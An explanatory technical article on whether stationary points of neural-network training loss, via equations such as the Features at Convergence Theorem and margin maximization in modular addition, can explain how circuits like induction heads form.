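# Do stationary points of the training loss explain how circuits form in neural networks?

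## Stationary points, circuits and the three questions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. A stationary point of the loss is a setting of the weights at which the slope is zero in every direction, so a training rule that follows the slope stops changing them. At such a point the weights must satisfy exact equations. Some researchers use these equations to explain the circuits inside trained networks, which are small groups of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Whether the equations can explain circuits depends on what exactly needs explaining.

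### How training moves the weights

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Every entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone increases. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights and repeats:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate) × gradient

Theorists often let the learning rate shrink towards zero, which turns the steps into a smooth path called the gradient flow. In practice, computing the full gradient over a large data set at every step takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is correct on average but has some error at almost every step.

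A zero gradient shows that the loss is level at a point, but not how it curves nearby. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive at a stationary point, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If some are zero, the Hessian may not be enough to classify the point. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) gives the example of the loss x⁴/4, which has zero curvature at x = 0 but still has its minimum there. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) explains that minima determine the properties of a fully trained network, while saddles help explain the path it takes during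 training.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, changes where the stationary points are. In plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the decay. At a stationary point of the loss with the penalty, the gradients of the original loss and the penalty cancel, so training on the original loss alone would still move the weights. Whether a point is stationary therefore depends on which loss is used.

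### Features and circuits

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these activations, usually as a direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the network's behaviour in the way its supposed meaning predicts. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A common way to find a circuit is to look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a given behaviour on a set of test queries.

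The induction head is a standard example of a circuit. It occurs in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a text introduces "Professor Okafor" and later reaches "Professor" again. The induction head finds the earlier "Professor" and makes "Okafor" a more likely next token. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), this takes two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The head in the earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also carries the information that the previous token was "Professor". When "Professor" appears again, the head in the later layer uses this information to find that position and copies "Okafor" into the prediction.

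*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why the circuit needs two layers. Before the first layer, "Okafor" and the second "Professor" share no information, so a single layer has nothing to match. Ordinary attention heads learn the two roles during standard training, without being designed for them.

### A network with two weights

A network far too small to hold an induction head can still have two parts that are useless without each other. Take f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, with a single training example whose input is 1 and whose target is 1. With weight decay, the loss is

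L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

At a stationary point both slopes are zero:

−w₂(1 − w₁w₂) + λw₁ = 0

−w₁(1 − w₁w₂) + λw₂ = 0

In each equation, the data's effect on one weight is proportional to the other weight, so if w₂ is zero, the data have no effect on w₁.

Multiplying the upper equation by w₁ and the lower one by w₂, then subtracting, cancels the data terms and leaves λ(w₁² − w₂²) = 0. The two weights therefore have the same magnitude for any positive λ. If they also have the same sign, so that both equal w, the equations reduce to w(1 − λ − w²) = 0, which gives w = 0 or w² = 1 − λ. If they have opposite signs, the equations reduce to w(1 + λ + w²) = 0, and the only solution is w = 0. With λ = 0.1, there are exactly three stationary points: the origin and the two points w₁ = w₂ = ±√0.9 ≈ ±0.949.

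The curvatures given by the Hessian show whether each stationary point is a minimum or a saddle. At the origin, the curvature is −0.9 along the direction in which both weights increase together and +1.1 along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases, so the origin is a saddle. At the other two points the curvatures are 1.8 and 0.2, both positive, so these are minima. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) establishes the same general pattern for products of weight matrices with weight decay, where each stationary point is either a local minimum or a saddle with some direction of strictly negative curvature.

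At both minima, weight decay keeps the network's output at 0.9, below the target of 1. Ladewig and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for linear networks (those whose layers only multiply and add) with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, each independent direction in the data has a strength s, and the squared weight for that direction at the minimum is s − λ, or zero if λ exceeds s. In their example the strengths are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, so a λ of 0.4 would reduce the weight for the weakest direction to zero and keep the other two directions. In the two-weight network s is 1, so at λ = 1 the minima merge at the origin and the trained network outputs zero for every input.

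Without weight decay (λ = 0), both slopes vanish whenever w₁w₂ = 1. Every point on that curve, including (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (100, 0.01), has zero loss and is therefore a minimum. The origin is still a saddle. A small penalty thus replaces an infinite curve of minima with two isolated ones. *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (2017) pointed out that the penalty constrains the number and type of stationary points, and this replacement is a simple example.

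### Three questions

**What structure does a stationary point require?** With λ = 0.1, any stationary point has weights of equal size, regardless of how training reached it. With λ = 0, the weights at a minimum only need to have a product of 1. Similar results exist for realistic networks. For example, *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a formula that networks trained with weight decay must satisfy once they converge.

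**Which of the possible solutions does training reach?** The two weights are equal in size at either minimum, but their shared sign depends on where training starts. Under gradient flow, the sum of the weights changes at the rate (w₁ + w₂)(1 − λ − w₁w₂), which is proportional to the sum itself, so the sum can never cross zero. Training therefore ends at the minimum whose weights have the same sign as the initial sum. If that sum is exactly zero, the weights converge to the saddle. The weights at both minima give the same function, 0.9x, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

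At λ = 0 the start decides much more. Wendin and Altafini show that the gradient flow then keeps w₁² − w₂² constant for the whole run. A start at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), while a start at (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, 0.79), because that is the only point on its path where the product is 1. With weight decay, the difference w₁² − w₂² instead shrinks toward zero in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time. The start therefore determines the relative size of the weights only when λ is zero. When λ is positive, the stationary point requires a particular relative size.

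Training can also fail to find a solution. If the network has a third weight, so that f(x) = w₃·w₂·w₁·x, and λ stays at 0.1, the origin becomes a local minimum. Near it, the data's contribution to each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two weights, which are both tiny, so weight decay is stronger. If all three weights start equal and below about 0.1, they shrink to zero and the network never learns. If they start equal but larger, they grow to about 0.96, where the gradient is also zero. Ladewig and colleagues find that linear networks with more than one hidden layer have both a minimum at zero and a useful one when weight decay is sufficiently weak.

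**How and when does the solution form?** In the two-weight example with λ = 0.1, if both weights start at 0.1, gradient flow takes about 2.5 units of time to bring the output to half its final level. If both start at 0.001, it takes about 7.6 units, and if both start at 0.000001, about 15.3. For most of that time the loss stays close to 0.5, and then it drops quickly. All three runs end at the same minimum, so an exact description of the minimum cannot distinguish between them. The delay depends on how close to the saddle the weights start and on the curvature there.

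The same three questions apply to an induction head, though the mathematics is much harder. The first is whether a zero gradient forces a transformer to contain a head that copies the previous token or merely permits one. The second is why training settles on this mechanism and these particular heads when others might have worked. The third is whether the previous-token head or the induction head forms first, and what triggers its formation. A good answer to one question may not help with the others.

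### Why the answer matters, and what stands in the way

Engineers specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. Interpretability research has mostly tried to close that gap by describing circuits in finished networks, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see ample room for work on how and why those circuits form. They hope that a theory of training could do for interpretability what evolution does for biology, by explaining the parts through the process that produced them. Someone who knows why a circuit forms can predict which data and settings will produce it, and which change would prevent it. The two-weight network is a simple example, since the formula w² = 1 − λ gives both the size of the solution and the amount of weight decay that eliminates it. Simon and colleagues also argue that such a theory matters for safety,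 because a technology is difficult to regulate when nobody can clearly describe it.

Researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity rather than to a lack of data. Explanations based on stationary points face a further obstacle because real training rarely reaches one. Wendin and Altafini prove that, for linear networks, even idealized gradient flow converges to a stationary point only as time goes to infinity. Practical runs end when the computing budget runs out or when performance on held-out data stops improving, often with the gradient still well away from zero.

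The noise in stochastic gradient descent can also push the weights off a minimum. Suppose that the two-weight network has two training examples, both with input 1, one with target 0.5 and the other with target 1.5. The average target is still 1, so the minima stay where they were. If the weights start exactly at √0.9 and the network trains on one example at a time, the example with the higher target gives a slope of about −0.47 for each weight, and the other gives about +0.47. The slopes average to zero, but neither is zero, so the first update moves the weights off the minimum.

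A natural reply is that near enough will do: if the gradient is small, the equations should nearly hold. How nearly depends on λ. Write g₁ and g₂ for the two slopes of the full loss at any setting of the weights, stationary or not. The subtraction that gave equal weights then gives

w₁² − w₂² = (w₁g₁ − w₂g₂)/λ

The error in the required structure is the leftover gradient divided by the weight decay. Weight decay is often small, so the error can be large even when the gradient is small. With λ = 0.001, for example, the output at the point (1.27, 0.79) matches the target almost perfectly, and the gradient has a length of only about 0.0015. But one weight is still about 60 per cent larger than the other, and under gradient flow the difference between their squares would take about 350 units of time to halve.

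## Equations that must hold at a stationary point

In the two-weight network, setting the gradient to zero gave one equation for each weight. Doing the same for a whole layer of a real network gives a single matrix equation that relates the layer's weights to the training examples.

### The weights as a sum over training examples

Take any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. For training example i, write hᵢ for the layer's input, so that its output is Whᵢ. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the example's loss with respect to that output, a list of how fast the loss rises as each output rises. By the chain rule, the gradient of the example's loss with respect to W is gᵢhᵢᵀ. This is an outer product, a table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in gᵢ times the b-th number in hᵢ. The gradient of the full loss averages these tables over the n training examples and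 adds λW for the weight decay. Setting it to zero gives

W = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

So the weights are a sum over training examples. Each example adds a copy of its input pattern to the rows of W, scaled by how much a change in each output would reduce its loss. An example with gᵢ = 0 adds nothing. If the network fitted every example so well that all the gᵢ were zero, W would also be zero, so a working network at such a point must keep some error on some examples. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.1, the output of 0.9 misses its target by 0.1, and the equation for the lower weight is w₁ = w₂ × 0.1/0.1.

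Because every row of W is a combination of the inputs hᵢ, directions perpendicular to all its training inputs have no effect on the layer's output. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, used this to explain when two networks can be merged by adding their weights. They trained pairs of networks on tasks whose inputs lay in perpendicular directions, then summed the weight matrices. After long enough training, the merged network did nearly as well on each task as the original had. Merging failed when the two tasks shared their input directions but had different labels. It also failed when weight decay was too weak, because traces of the random starting weights remained and responded to the other task's inputs.

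### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Multiplying both sides from the left by Wᵀ turns the left side into WᵀW, the feature matrix. For any input direction v of length one, vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so this matrix records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. On the right, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ₕℓᵢ. The result is

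WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, the later version of *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, named the equation after that title. It applies to every weight matrix that affects the network only through the product Wh, and they describe it as a straightforward modification of the zero-gradient condition. It also has a backward form, which describes the directions of the layer's output instead of its input:

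WWᵀ = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (Whᵢ) gᵢᵀ

For the lower weight of the two-weight network, the left side of FACT is w₁² and the right side is w₁w₂(1 − w₁w₂)/λ. With λ = 0.1, both sides equal 0.9 at either minimum and 0 at the saddle. Partway through training, at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 1.875, which is larger because the weight is still growing.

Every stationary point satisfies this equation, but not every point that satisfies it is stationary, because multiplying by Wᵀ discards information. At w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, it discards all of it. Both sides of the equation are zero, but the slope for w₁ is −1, so gradient descent would immediately change w₁.

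### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The Neural Feature Ansatz is an older alternative to FACT that came from experiments. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed that a trained layer amplifies the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. The paper measures this sensitivity by taking the gradient of the output (not the loss) with respect to the layer's input, forming the gradient's outer product with itself, and averaging over the training examples. The ansatz states that WᵀW is proportional to some power s of this average gradient outer product, where s is usually ½.

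In the two-weight network, the output changes with the input at the rate w₁w₂, so the average gradient outer product is (w₁w₂)². Its square root equals w₁² whenever the two weights are equal, including at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, where FACT fails badly. The Ansatz can therefore hold throughout training. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves this for linear networks with any number of layers L under gradient flow, with the power 1/L in place of the square root, if the starting weights of neighbouring layers match in a certain way. If they do not match, weight decay removes the discrepancy, as it does in the two-weight network.

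Nonlinear networks can break the Ansatz. Tansley and colleagues consider the target [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, where the brackets replace negative numbers with zero. This operation, called ReLU, is the most familiar nonlinearity in neural networks. A network with two ReLU neurons represents the target exactly when each neuron reads one input, and its feature matrix is then the identity. But both neurons are active on a quarter of the inputs, which puts nonzero entries off the diagonal of the average gradient outer product:

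¼ × (2 1; 1 2)

No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. A wider network can fit the same target and satisfy the Ansatz, so the counterexample shows only that the Ansatz does not always hold. It may still be a good approximation.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) found a mismatch in trained ReLU networks as well. Between 83 and 90 per cent of the gradient outer product lay in the subspace relevant to the task, compared with 29 to 50 per cent of the layer's squared weights. This rules out s = 1 for those networks. The experiment did not test s = ½, and the result is weaker evidence against that value because taking a square root evens out the large and small directions, which would narrow the gap.

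### Tests on trained networks

Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the two formulas on five-layer ReLU networks. They trained them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, until the training loss on a batch fell to 0.001. They then measured how well each formula's prediction correlated with the actual feature matrix. The figures for the first layer, with the Ansatz at s = ½, were:

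| | MNIST, 60,000 images | MNIST, 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, λ = 0.0001 | CIFAR-10, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 0.830 |
| Ansatz | 0.909 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.793 |

FACT has the highest correlation in three of the four columns. Because FACT is a theorem, its correlation would have to be 1 at an exact stationary point, so its figures mostly measure how close training came to such a point. The networks stopped at a low loss, which does not guarantee a small gradient, and a small λ again magnifies the error. Correlation also ignores overall scale, so a high value does not show that the two sides are equal in size.

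When Boix-Adsera and colleagues followed the CIFAR-10 networks through training, FACT correlated poorly with the feature matrices for most of the run, while the layers were acquiring their features. The correlation rose sharply near the end. A version that forces the right side of the equation to be symmetric did somewhat better along the way. They see the poor correlation earlier in training as a potential limit on using FACT to study how features evolve.

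To distinguish the formulas more clearly, the same team constructed a dataset on which the Ansatz had to fail. Each input has four numbers, and the target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. About one sample in 100,000 is a random combination of zeros, ones and twos, and the rest are all (1, 1, 0, 0). On this common input, the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the average gradient outer product. But x₃x₄ has a coefficient fifty times larger, and the network needs larger weights to compute it. After a million training steps, FACT reached a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the true feature matrix (1 would mean the two matrices are proportional), while the Ansatz stayed below 0.068.

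FACT gets this right because it sums over examples. Only samples with a nonzero x₃ can contribute to the third column of the sum. They are extremely rare, but λ is also one in 100,000, and dividing by it offsets their rarity. The paper proves that, for any power s, suitable settings can bring the Ansatz's correlation arbitrarily close to zero. The dataset is artificial, and the paper presents it as a worst case.

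### Low-rank weights

The basic relation also limits the rank of a layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the layer can use. An outer product has rank one, but a sum of many can have a high rank unless the terms share a direction. The terms do share a direction in a linear network with a single output. The later layers always multiply by the same matrices, so the gradient at a layer's output is the same vector for every example, up to a scaling factor. The sum over examples is therefore one column times one row. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori conclude that all the weight matrices in such a network have rank one at a stationary point, whatever the data.

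The argument fails for ReLU networks because their neurons switch on and off depending on the example. A weaker result holds for nonlinear networks. It bounds the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch an input, divided by the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and falls as the weight spreads over more directions. At a stationary point of a K-layer network with training loss L, the average ratio across layers must be at least √(λ / L^(1/2 − 1/K)).

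With ordinary settings, this bound can be uninformative. For three layers, λ = 0.0001 and a loss of 0.01, it requires an average ratio of about 0.015, but every matrix with 1,000 rows already has a ratio of at least 0.032. The trend is more informative than the bound, as Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori found that stronger weight decay raised the average ratio in small ReLU networks even when the network misclassified many of its training examples. Weight decay can thus produce low-rank matrices in a network that has learned little. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that too much weight decay shrinks the weights to zero.

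Low rank is also poor evidence that a network has reached a stationary point. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derived low rank without assuming convergence. Weight decay gradually erases old weights, so the current matrix consists mostly of recent batch gradients, to which each example contributes a rank-one term. Their bound on the rank can be large, but it does not grow with the size of the network. In image classifiers, they confirmed that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay lower the rank, with little effect on accuracy on new images.

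A much stronger conclusion follows if every small batch has a zero gradient. Swapping one example in a batch for another then doesn't change the gradient, so all the examples must contribute the same outer product, and W has rank one. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks, with a rank of at most two in the general case. It notes that the assumption may be unrealistic, and proves that the weights stay close to a low-rank matrix when the batch gradients are small but not zero.

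### Neural collapse

Training a classifier well past the point where it fits its data often produces a pattern called neural collapse in its last layers. The representations of all the training images in a class converge to a single point, the class averages spread out symmetrically, and the final layer's weights line up with those averages. Most early theory treated the representations as free variables and so left out the rest of the network.

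*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that covers the training of the whole network. The core of the argument requires that the network fit its labels closely and that its last two layers, both linear, be balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ is close to W₁W₁ᵀ, where W₂ is the final layer and W₁ the one before it. At a stationary point this balance is exact, because the backward form for one linear layer and FACT for the next have the same right side. A close fit forces images of the same class to have nearly the same output, so any remaining differences between their representations must lie in directions that the final layer maps to zero. Balance prevents the layer before it from producing anything in those directions.

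To show that gradient descent brings about both facts, the proof assumes:

- squared-error loss, with small weight decay and small steps
- at least two linear layers at the end of the network
- a first layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and later layers that never widen
- a smooth activation function whose slope stays above zero, which excludes ReLU itself
- starting weights that satisfy a particular inequality, for example a very small second layer and large other layers

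The loss first falls quickly, and then weight decay slowly balances the linear layers over a time roughly proportional to 1/λ. This establishes that each class converges to a point. To show that the classes are arranged symmetrically and align with the final weights, Jacot and colleagues also need a long stack of linear layers and a solution that is either nearly optimal or stable at a large learning rate. A zero gradient alone would not be enough for any of these results, because a network whose weights are all zero has a zero gradient and balanced layers but has learned nothing.

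The choice of training algorithm also matters. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the gradients at the network's outputs add up to zero for each example. Summing over all examples shows that each column of the final weight matrix must also add up to zero at a stationary point, which neural collapse requires too. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far these column sums were from zero across about 3,900 training runs. Adam, an algorithm that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, usually reduced this measure when weight decay was part of the loss. AdamW, which rescales the gradient of the data loss but applies weight decay separately, did not. In one comparison on images of clothing, the measure ended at 0.34 with Adam, but with AdamW it rose during training and ended at 5.33. The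 spread within each class still fell by 97 per cent under AdamW, so part of neural collapse still occurred.

AdamW does not settle at stationary points of the loss with the usual penalty, because it balances weight decay against a rescaled gradient. AdamW is a standard choice for training language models, so FACT in its plain form does not describe where a model trained this way would settle, even with unlimited training.

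### From the equations to circuits

If a transformer did reach an exact stationary point, FACT would hold for every weight matrix in its induction circuit. That would not show that the equation explains why the circuit exists. Both sides of the equation depend on the network's weights. The inputs hᵢ depend on the earlier layers, and the gradients depend on the later layers and on W itself. Weights that satisfy the equation are consistent with the data, but many different sets of weights can satisfy it.

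An attention head whose weights are all zero satisfies the stationarity equations. The head has four weight matrices. Two determine which tokens it attends to, and the other two determine what it copies and how it writes that to the output. When all four are zero, the gradient for each is also zero, because each one's effect depends on others that are zero. If we set every head in a transformer to zero and train the remaining weights to a stationary point, the network satisfies all the equations without any induction head, so a zero gradient does not guarantee that one has formed. This solution may well be a saddle that training would leave, but FACT holds at both saddles and minima, so satisfying it does not show which of the two a network has reached.

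The feature matrix also contains too little information about individual neurons. If Q is any rotation, then (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW, so rotating a layer's outputs leaves the feature matrix unchanged. For example, in the network that computes [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, each neuron receives one input. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees gives one neuron that receives 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ and another that receives −0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. The feature matrix is the identity in both cases, but on the input (1, 0) the original network outputs 1 and the rotated one outputs 0.71. The backward form doesn't distinguish them either, since WWᵀ is also the identity for both. Finding out what each neuron does, or which neuron in one layer feeds which in the next, requires looking at W itself.

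The zero-gradient condition is also less informative without weight decay. At λ = 0, it requires only that the outer products gᵢhᵢᵀ add up to zero. Every network that fits its training data perfectly meets that condition, whatever mechanism it uses. Boix-Adsera and colleagues raise the possibility that a related formula, which describes the network through the similarity of its training examples, could avoid dividing by λ.

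### Does iterating the equation recover features?

Defenders of FACT can answer that it is more useful in practice than these objections suggest. Their evidence comes from kernel machines, which predict the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine uses a fixed measure of similarity and learns no features. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* introduced the Ansatz together with the recursive feature machine, which transforms the inputs by a matrix W before comparing them. The machine starts with W equal to the identity, fits the predictor, uses the Ansatz to compute a new W from that predictor, and repeats the last two steps. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among the applications of these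 machines.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the Ansatz with FACT in this loop and tried it on three kinds of task.

- On 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.22 per cent with FACT, 85.10 with the Ansatz and 83.71 with no feature learning.
- In the sparse parity task, the label depends on the sign of the product of two, three or four coordinates out of 50. Within five rounds, both versions found the coordinates that mattered. With four relevant coordinates and less data, the FACT version also showed the sudden improvement familiar from neural networks.
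- For addition modulo 61 (where sums wrap around like hours on a clock), both versions trained on half of the possible sums and reached 100 per cent on the other half. As in neural networks, success on the unseen sums came late.

These are real successes, and no one specified which features the machines should find. FACT evidently contains useful information about which input directions matter. But the loop also supplies a kernel, a starting matrix and a complete refit of the predictor in every round, none of which are in the equation.

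The two-weight network shows how much the refit contributes. Each round refits w₂ to its best value for the current w₁, then uses the right side of FACT as the next w₁². With λ = 0.1 and a start at w₁² = 1, the successive values are 1, 0.826, 0.963 and 0.852, and they converge to 0.9. If w₁² starts very near zero, it grows about a hundredfold in the first round, so the loop leaves the saddle almost immediately, while gradient flow stays near it for a long time. The loop reaches the right solution, but its steps give no information about how long training would take or what would happen along the way.

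The loop also doesn't always converge by itself. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.001, each swing around the solution is only about 0.2 per cent smaller than the one before. Taking the geometric mean of the old and new values removes the problem. With λ = 0.1, the sequence becomes 1, 0.909, 0.901. Boix-Adsera and colleagues needed the same kind of averaging for modular addition, where the plain FACT update often failed to converge. On sparse parities, they had to stop early because further rounds made the method unstable.

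The near-tie with the Ansatz also complicates the case. Only FACT must hold at a stationary point, yet both formulas produced about equally good predictors, so stationarity alone cannot explain the loop's success. The proposed explanation is that the Ansatz works because it approximates FACT. For a common class of kernels, both updates add up the same terms over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they measure the similarity of each pair. In the modular addition task, the two measures were almost exactly proportional. This explanation is plausible, but the direct check covers only that task.

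A kernel machine has no neurons or attention heads, so even a perfect match would concern input directions, not circuits. The match is also imperfect. On modular addition, both versions learned matrices built from circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* reports that the blocks differed even though the task and training examples were identical, and suggests that almost any random circulant matrix would work.

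## Modular addition and the choice among solutions

Many different solutions have zero gradient, so explaining a circuit by where training ends requires a further condition. The most successful attempt uses the very strict condition that the network must separate right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible gap for a given total size of weights. In one small arithmetic task, modular addition, this condition determines what every neuron computes.

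### The Fourier algorithm

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, the answer for 3 and 6 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. The network scores each possible answer c and predicts the one with the highest score.

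In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on this task and found that it placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. The angle for a is 2πka/p, where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The score for each answer c is then

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the correct remainder. For a = 3, b = 6 and p = 7, the scores are:

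| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the margin (the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one) is only 0.38. There are only three distinct frequencies, since k = 4, 5 and 6 repeat the same waves. Each gives its highest wrong score to different answers, and adding all three together gives every wrong answer the same score.

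To compute these scores, a network has to multiply. The cosine above expands into four products, one of which is cos(2πka/p)·cos(2πkb/p)·cos(2πkc/p). Two neurons that square their inputs can together multiply x and y, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. With two neurons for each of the four products, the network uses eight neurons per frequency.

### Why the widest margin requires waves

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training finds this algorithm rather than another. They studied a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u and v for the two inputs, and w for the answers. For inputs a and b, it adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the score of answer c.

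The analysis starts from a 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues about what happens as weight decay, λ, approaches zero. Under cross-entropy loss, once a network gets every training example right, larger scores always lower the loss further, and only weight decay limits their growth. As λ approaches zero, the weights grow without limit and the examples with the smallest margin dominate the loss. For weights of a given size, the loss is then lowest when the smallest margin is as large as possible. The theorem states that the global minimizers of the loss approach this maximum.

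Finding the network with the largest minimum margin directly is hard, because improving the worst example may make another one the worst. Morwani and colleagues instead look for a certificate, which consists of a network and a weighting of the examples. The network must have the highest weighted average margin of any network of its size, and the weighting must fall only on examples where that network's margin is smallest. The network's weighted average margin then equals its smallest margin. No other network of that size has a higher weighted average, and a network's smallest margin can't exceed its weighted average, so no other network of that size has a larger smallest margin.

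Modular addition treats all inputs alike, so they weight all p² pairs equally. They also replace the highest wrong score with the average wrong score. This can only raise the margin, but it lets them split the total into separate contributions from each neuron. If û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(j) are the strengths of frequency j in a neuron's three lists, and the phases of its waves line up, the neuron's contribution is proportional to

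Σⱼ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(j)

while the sum of all the squared strengths is fixed. A product of three strengths rewards concentration. Suppose a neuron has strength 1 at a single frequency in each list, for a contribution of 1. If it divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.707 and each product to 0.354, and the total is only 0.707. The best neuron therefore puts everything into one frequency, the same one in all three lists.

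The proof then combines such neurons into a network, with eight for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies. This network gives every wrong answer the same score, as in the bottom row of the table. The average wrong score therefore equals the highest one, so the replacement made earlier does not change the network's margin. Every input also has the same margin, so the proof can weight the inputs equally, which completes the certificate.

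On each input, any network with the maximum margin must give all the wrong answers the same score, so its scores have a single spike at the correct answer. A spike contains every frequency in equal measure, and each neuron supplies only one frequency, so at least one neuron must supply each frequency.

The result holds under several conditions:

- p is an odd prime, and the network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons without biases
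- there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons
- the training data include every possible pair of inputs
- the size of the weights is measured by an unusual norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's full weight vector, adds the cubes and takes the cube root

The requirement that every frequency appear depends on this choice of norm. Scores in this network grow with the cube of the weights, so under this norm, a fixed total norm produces the same total output however many neurons share it. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, and under that norm, spreading the same total over more neurons lowers the output. With p = 59, for example, a network built from the same eight-neuron blocks has an 8 per cent larger margin under the ordinary norm if it uses only the frequencies 3, 15 and 17 than if it uses all 29.

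### Predictions and trained networks

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71, with the unusual norm as the penalty. The margin approached the predicted maximum, and nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights was at a single frequency. They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary squared penalty, which the theorem does not cover. In that network, the strongest frequency typically had about 90 per cent of the power in a neuron's input weights, so the single-frequency prediction held only approximately. All 35 frequencies appeared in both networks, in roughly equal numbers.

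That last result is weaker evidence for margin maximization than it looks. If each of 500 neurons were assigned one of the 35 frequencies at random, the chance of any frequency being missing would be less than 1 in 50,000. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar account based on training in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. In their analysis, frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the one that starts with the largest strength and the best-aligned phases wins. All 11 frequencies appeared in their experiment with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons. The end point and the starting weights are therefore separate explanations for the same set of frequencies, but only the starting weights explain which neuron gets which frequency.

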